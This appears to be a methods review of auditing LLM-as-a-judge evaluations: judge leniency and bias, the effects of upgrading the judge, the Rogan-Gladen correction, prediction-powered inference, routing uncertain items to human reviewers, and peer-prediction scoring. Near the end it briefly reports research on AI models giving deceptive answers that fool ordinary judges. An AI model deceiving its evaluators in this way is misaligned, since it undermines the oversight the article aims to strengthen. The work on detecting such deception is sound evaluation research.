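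But the clinicians also differed from each other, with one accepting 52% of the answers and the other 70%, which was within the judges' range. Afrasyab also found that 14 of the 33 shortened prompts behind these answers could still be answered properly, and that some were administrative requests that should not have been tested for caution. On the 28 answers where important clinical information really was missing, the gap between the judges' average and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. Faulty prompts therefore do not seem to explain the judges' leniency, although Afrasyab alone decided which prompts to include.

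Judges also tended to favour answers from their own provider, and removing those verdicts changed which model appeared most cautious.

### What happens when the judge changes

Comparison with human labels validates only the judge that was tested, and providers replace their models every few months. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Their main comparison covered eight models from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, with GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for reference. Two of the datasets, PandaLM and a sample from Chatbot Arena, contain human preferences. Another, Judge's Verdict, contains 200 technical answers that humans labelled on a three-level scale.

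| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The larger Qwen3 model was much better on LLMBar, where a wrong answer is written to look attractive, but slightly less accurate on two of the other datasets. Yang and colleagues tested 18 upgrades from one model to the next in its family. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only two clear improvements, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. None of the newer MiniMax releases was clearly better than the one before.

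Improving the judge can make a series of measurements misleading. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly. The old judge passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its overall pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. The new judge passes 98% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its pass rate is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 84.4%. The new judge is better at recognising both kinds of answer, but its pass rate is further from the chatbot's actual accuracy because the old judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel out. Someone comparing the two pass rates would think the chatbot had improved.

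To separate the two effects, an auditor can have both judges grade a fixed set of old answers before switching. Any difference in the pass rate on those answers comes from the change of judge. The auditor also needs to check the new judge against labels, since the old judge's validation does not carry over.

Biases can also vary with the judge. Reversing the order of two LLMBar answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts (correlation −0.96), which supports the pattern in Norman and colleagues' results. Padding an answer with harmless text still affected the MiniMax judges about 13% of the time. Norman and colleagues had found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts, but the padding test is more informative because it separates length from quality.

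Changing the software around a judge can affect results as much as changing the judge. In Yang and colleagues' debate experiment, when the smallest Qwen3 model was paired with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and did not save the replies, so some of the apparent improvement may come from replies that became readable. Debate between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy, about the same as GLM-5.1 alone. Yang and colleagues recommend saving every raw reply and reporting how many the software could not read.

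### When agreement has tracked correctness

Model judges matched people most closely when asked whether a reply helped or refused, which is visible in the text. People answering separately also agreed with one another on this question. Vaguer questions, such as whether an analysis is comprehensive or a medical answer is cautious enough, require each judge to supply its own standard. Models with similar training may supply similar standards, and would then agree for reasons unrelated to what the auditor wants to know.

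Agreement between people is a useful first test of whether a question is clear enough. If two experts cannot agree on thirty items, the auditor should rewrite the rubric before comparing any judges. But the crowdworkers' summary ratings show that people can agree on a standard that does not serve the audit's purpose, so the auditor should also check that the labels separate answers known to differ in the relevant way.

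Models often make the same mistakes on difficult science questions, even when each question is clear and has one correct option. Agreement is most trustworthy when the judges can find the answer in the material they have, and when a labelled sample of similar items has confirmed that they do. This confirmation applies only to the judges, prompt and type of item in the sample.

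## Estimating accuracy from few trusted labels, or none

The judge in the earlier example passes 900 of 1,000 answers. Suppose an auditor tests it on answers that people have labelled and finds that it passes 96% of the correct ones but fails only 25% of the incorrect ones. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested were about this lenient. These two rates are enough to estimate how many of the 1,000 answers are correct.

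### Correcting the pass rate

Let θ be the share of answers that are correct, p the judge's pass rate, and TPR and TNR its true positive and true negative rates. The judge's passes include correct answers that it recognised and incorrect answers that it missed:

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease. For the 1,000 answers, it gives

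θ = (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) ≈ 0.714

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 686 | 214 | 900 |
| Judge fails | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Total | 714 | 286 | 1,000 |

About 29% of the answers are wrong, although the judge marked only 10% as wrong. The correction estimates the total number of wrong answers but does not identify which of the answers the judge passed are the 214 wrong ones.

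The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is Youden's J, the gap between the judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect answers. It is only 0.21 here, so small errors in TPR or TNR change the estimate substantially. If the TNR were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the estimate would fall from 71% to 62.5%. If J were 0, the judge would pass correct and incorrect answers equally often, and we could not estimate θ from its pass rate.

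The formula can also give impossible results. A judge with these rates should pass between 75% of answers (if all are wrong) and 96% (if all are right). If it passed 70%, the estimated accuracy would be −24%, a sign that the rates are imprecise or do not apply to these answers.

### How error in the two rates widens the interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language model judges. If the auditor estimates the rates from m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect labelled answers, and the judge then grades n others, the variance of the estimate is approximately

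[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / J²

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited numbers of verdicts, correct labelled answers and incorrect labelled answers. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, by a factor of about 23 when J is 0.21.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers, of which about 143 are correct and 57 are not. The 95% interval for the lenient judge is then 71% plus or minus 21 percentage points. If the auditor knew both rates exactly, the margin would be 9 points. But the share of correct answers among the 200 labelled ones estimates θ with a margin of only 6 points, so the auditor would do better to use that share and ignore the judge.

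Lee and colleagues worked out how good a judge must be for the correction to give a better estimate than the labels alone. If the judge's two rates are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited verdicts. At 90%, the correction improves the estimate only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

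Too few labels can make the correction useless. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the true negative rate, which was estimated from 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the true negative rate on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

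If an auditor looked for more incorrect answers among those the judge failed, the true negative rate would look too high, because this search misses the incorrect answers that the judge passed. Labelling a random sample avoids this, but finding 100 incorrect answers would take about 350 labels in this example.

### Why the labelled answers must resemble the rest

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled answers and the rest, because the formula uses the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers separately. But incorrect answers must be equally easy to recognise in both groups.

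This condition can fail when the answers come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to mathematics and biology questions. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the estimates.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
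| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, same rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

Gemma was better at biology, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and correcting them with shared rates made the error much worse. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one set of rates could not describe both. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead that did not exist.

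Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its interval, before comparing them. This reduces the savings, since it takes labels from every model.

Jain and colleagues had more success by assuming that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. They had pass rates for every combination of 14 judges and 14 models, and human labels for some of the models' feedback. They looked for the judges' error rates and the models' accuracies that best reproduced all 196 pass rates. With labels for five models, the largest error in a model's estimated accuracy was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for their minority veto. The assumption held well enough for feedback on student programs but not for Fiedler's biology questions.

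Error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a classifier's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704, assuming they stayed constant. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of machine faults, corrects each group of alarms separately. It assumes that human reviewers wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of false alarms in the easier groups and 15% to 30% in the hardest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar approach for language model judges, with error rates that can differ between groups of outputs.

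### Prediction-powered inference

If 200 labels can be more informative than 1,000 verdicts, it makes sense to start from the labels and use the judge only to refine the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. With Ŷ as the judge's verdict and Y as the correct label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), the estimate of a mean is

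θ = (1/n) Σ Ŷ_i − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

The first term is the judge's pass rate on the n unlabelled answers. The second is how much the judge overstates accuracy on the m labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 unlabelled answers and 180 of 200 labelled ones, but people accept only 143 of the 200. The judge overstates accuracy by 37/200, or 18.5 points, so the estimate is 90 − 18.5 = 71.5%.

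The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample from the same source. A poor judge still adds noise, however. *PPI++* (2023) reduces it with a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

θ = accuracy on labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The software sets λ to the value that minimises the variance, about 0.4 for the lenient judge.

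*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. Its formulas give the following 95% margins, in percentage points, for 200 random labels and 1,000 verdicts when 71.4% of the answers are correct.

| Method | Lenient judge (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) | Better judge (TPR 95%, TNR 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20.8 | 5.2 |
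| Prediction-powered inference | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| PPI++ | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Even with PPI++, the lenient judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth only about 18 extra labels. The better judge's are worth about 290.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and labels were available for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Even 27 points is too wide to separate closely matched models, though each comparison had fewer than 50 labels.

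Prediction-powered inference is more sensitive than the Rogan–Gladen correction to a difference in the share of correct answers between the labelled set and the main set. If half the labelled answers were correct, the lenient judge would pass 85.5% of them and overstate accuracy by 35.5 points. Subtracting those 35.5 points from its 90% pass rate on the main set gives 54.5%, far below the true 71.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 71.4%, apart from sampling error. It therefore suits an old labelled set if the judge is accurate and its error rates have not changed, while PPI++ suits a fresh random sample.

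According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the predictions must also be independent of the data used for the correction. An auditor who adjusts the prompt until the judge does well on the 200 labelled answers will underestimate the judge's errors on the others.

PPI++ did not fully solve Fiedler's biology problem either. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8.

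### The most that a judge can save

The value of a judge's verdicts depends on their correlation ρ with the correct labels. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ makes m labels worth

m / (1 − ρ²)

For the lenient judge, ρ² is 0.10, so 200 labels could never be worth more than about 222.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

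An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. The most informative judge with that accuracy fails all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Most judges with that accuracy are less useful. For example, a judge that passes every answer is also right 90 times, but its verdicts don't improve the estimate. If the model and the judge both have accuracy θ of at least one half, the most informative judge makes each label worth 2θ labels, which cannot exceed 2.

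The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger judge. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved even fewer trusted labels than the theory allows. The limit does not apply to a judge that is more accurate at checking answers than the model is at producing them, for example because it has a reference solution or can run the code.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

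Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether a judge could replace one of several human annotators. Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test for this in 2025. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, compare how closely that person and the judge match the remaining people.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
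4. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance ε, chosen in advance to reflect how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat for each person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three clinicians label 100 medical answers. The judge does at least as well as the first clinician on 85 answers, and the clinician does at least as well as the judge on 88. The gap of 3 percentage points is within an allowance of 10, but its standard error is about 5 points, so the evidence that the true gap is below 10 is not significant at the 5% level. With the same percentages on 200 answers, it would be significant before any adjustment for testing three clinicians.

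A judge that passes matches the group about as well as one of its members does, within the allowance. Its verdicts may still be wrong, and the result depends on which people the auditor chose, as the experts and crowdworkers who rated the same summaries showed. If the judge and the annotators share a misconception, it helps the judge pass. The test items must also be representative of those the judge will evaluate later.

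### Accepting some verdicts and sending the rest to people

A judge that cannot replace people on every item may still be reliable on some of them. In 2025, Jaehun Jung and colleagues proposed a way to accept only the verdicts in which the judge is confident enough. The auditor chooses a maximum rate of disagreement with people, such as 10%, and the probability of staying within it, such as 95%. The auditor then uses a set of labelled items to calculate how confident the judge must be for a verdict to be accepted. Kohli describes the method as offering provable guarantees.

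The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps, counting at each step how many accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels. If 100 labelled items clear the threshold, at most four verdicts may disagree with their labels. With a true disagreement rate of 10%, four or fewer disagreements would occur by chance only 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted items to pass. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed.

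Jung and colleagues gave the model examples of several annotators' labels, had it imitate each annotator, and measured confidence by how often the imitations agreed. An item whose confidence falls below a threshold can go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and then to a person if that model's confidence is also too low.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but people then have to check more answers. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers in Ding's test were wrong, so with a target error rate of 10%, a procedure based on self-consistency would accept very few answers, if any, and people would have to check the rest.

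The guarantee covers the average over all accepted items, so a judge could meet a 10% error target overall and still be wrong about most questions on one rare disease. The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones, so changing the judge, prompt or topic requires a new threshold.

### Which items people should check

Auditors often have people review the items on which judges disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked models to work out the laws of three imaginary or historical worlds, including one where force is proportional to velocity. A Claude model and a GPT model judged each response. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the responses for a world, a person reviewed every disagreement.

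All three worlds exceeded the threshold. The reviewer sided with GPT in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotle's mechanics, but with Claude in 10 of 12 about the force-and-velocity world and 12 of 18 about the third. An auditor who chose which judge to trust based on the first set of disputes would have chosen the wrong one for the other two.

Such a review misses the errors that judges share, which were common in Kohli's panel. Checking a random sample of the items on which the judges agree gives an estimate of how many shared errors there are.

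In the earlier example, two judges agree on 850 of 1,000 answers. Suppose a person reviews all 150 disputed answers and a random 100 of the agreed ones, and finds the judges wrong on nine of the 100. The best estimate is that about 77 of the 850 agreed verdicts are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 124. If the person had found no errors among the 100, the 850 could still include up to about 25 wrong verdicts.

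The best way to divide a limited number of reviews between disputed and agreed answers depends on the purpose of the reviews. Reviewing disputed answers finds the most mistakes to correct. If the first judge is wrong on half of them, 100 reviews will find about 50 of its errors, compared with nine among the agreed answers. The most precise estimate of that judge's overall error rate, however, comes from using about 76 of the 100 reviews on agreed answers, because that group is much larger.

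The auditor must then weight each group by its size:

0.85 × 9% + 0.15 × 50% ≈ 15%

Pooling the 100 reviews without weighting them would give about 19%, because disputed answers make up 24% of the reviews but only 15% of the full set. An auditor can likewise review uncertain or high-risk items more often, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

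### Scoring judges without any labels

Without trusted labels, an auditor can only compare the judges' reports with one another. Peer prediction, a family of methods from economics, rewards a report for how much it helps to predict another judge's report on the same item. Rewarding plain agreement does not work, because two judges that pass every item always agree.

In the example with two judges, the second fails 10% of answers overall but 25% of those that the first one fails. A "fail" from the first judge therefore makes a "fail" from the second more likely. A judge that passes everything gives no information about the other judge's verdicts.

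One version of the method compares two judges' agreement on the same item with their agreement on different items:

score = share of agreement on the same item − share of agreement on different items

For the two judges, this is 0.85 − 0.82 = 0.03, the numerator of Cohen's kappa. If either judge passed everything, the two shares would be equal and the score would be 0.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, it is possible to break the expected score into two parts:

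score = 2 × [θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂ + shared error]

J₁ and J₂ are the judges' values of Youden's J. "Shared error" is the average covariance between their verdicts, taken separately for correct and incorrect answers. If shared error is zero and the other judges are better than chance, a more accurate judge gets a higher score, so the auditor can rank the judges without knowing whether any of the answers are correct.

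Suppose half the answers are correct. Judge A recognises 90% of both correct and incorrect answers, and judges B and C each recognise 65%. The table gives each judge's average score against the other two.

| Judge | Errors independent | B and C give identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.31 |

When B and C make the same mistakes, the most accurate judge gets the lowest score. The method cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct verdicts, because both help predict another judge's verdict.

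Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Shengwei Xu and colleagues (2024) scored reviews of scientific papers by how much information they carried about other reviews of the same paper. Rewording or lengthening a review could raise its score from a GPT-4o judge, but had less effect on the information-based score. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a small model to measure how much one model's answer helped to predict another's. The resulting score separated honest answers from deceptive ones even when the models being tested were far larger than the small model, a situation in which an ordinary judge was easily fooled.

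Both results concern padded or falsified answers. A model that honestly repeats a common misconception is a harder case, because other models with similar training may repeat it too. The original methods also assume that participants care about the reward and do not coordinate. A language model responds to the score only if developers train it to, and such training could reward models for adopting the same habits.

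Peer scores can still reveal a judge whose verdicts correlate only weakly with those of the other judges. Such a judge is either unreliable or detecting something the others miss, and a person has to check some of its verdicts to find out which.
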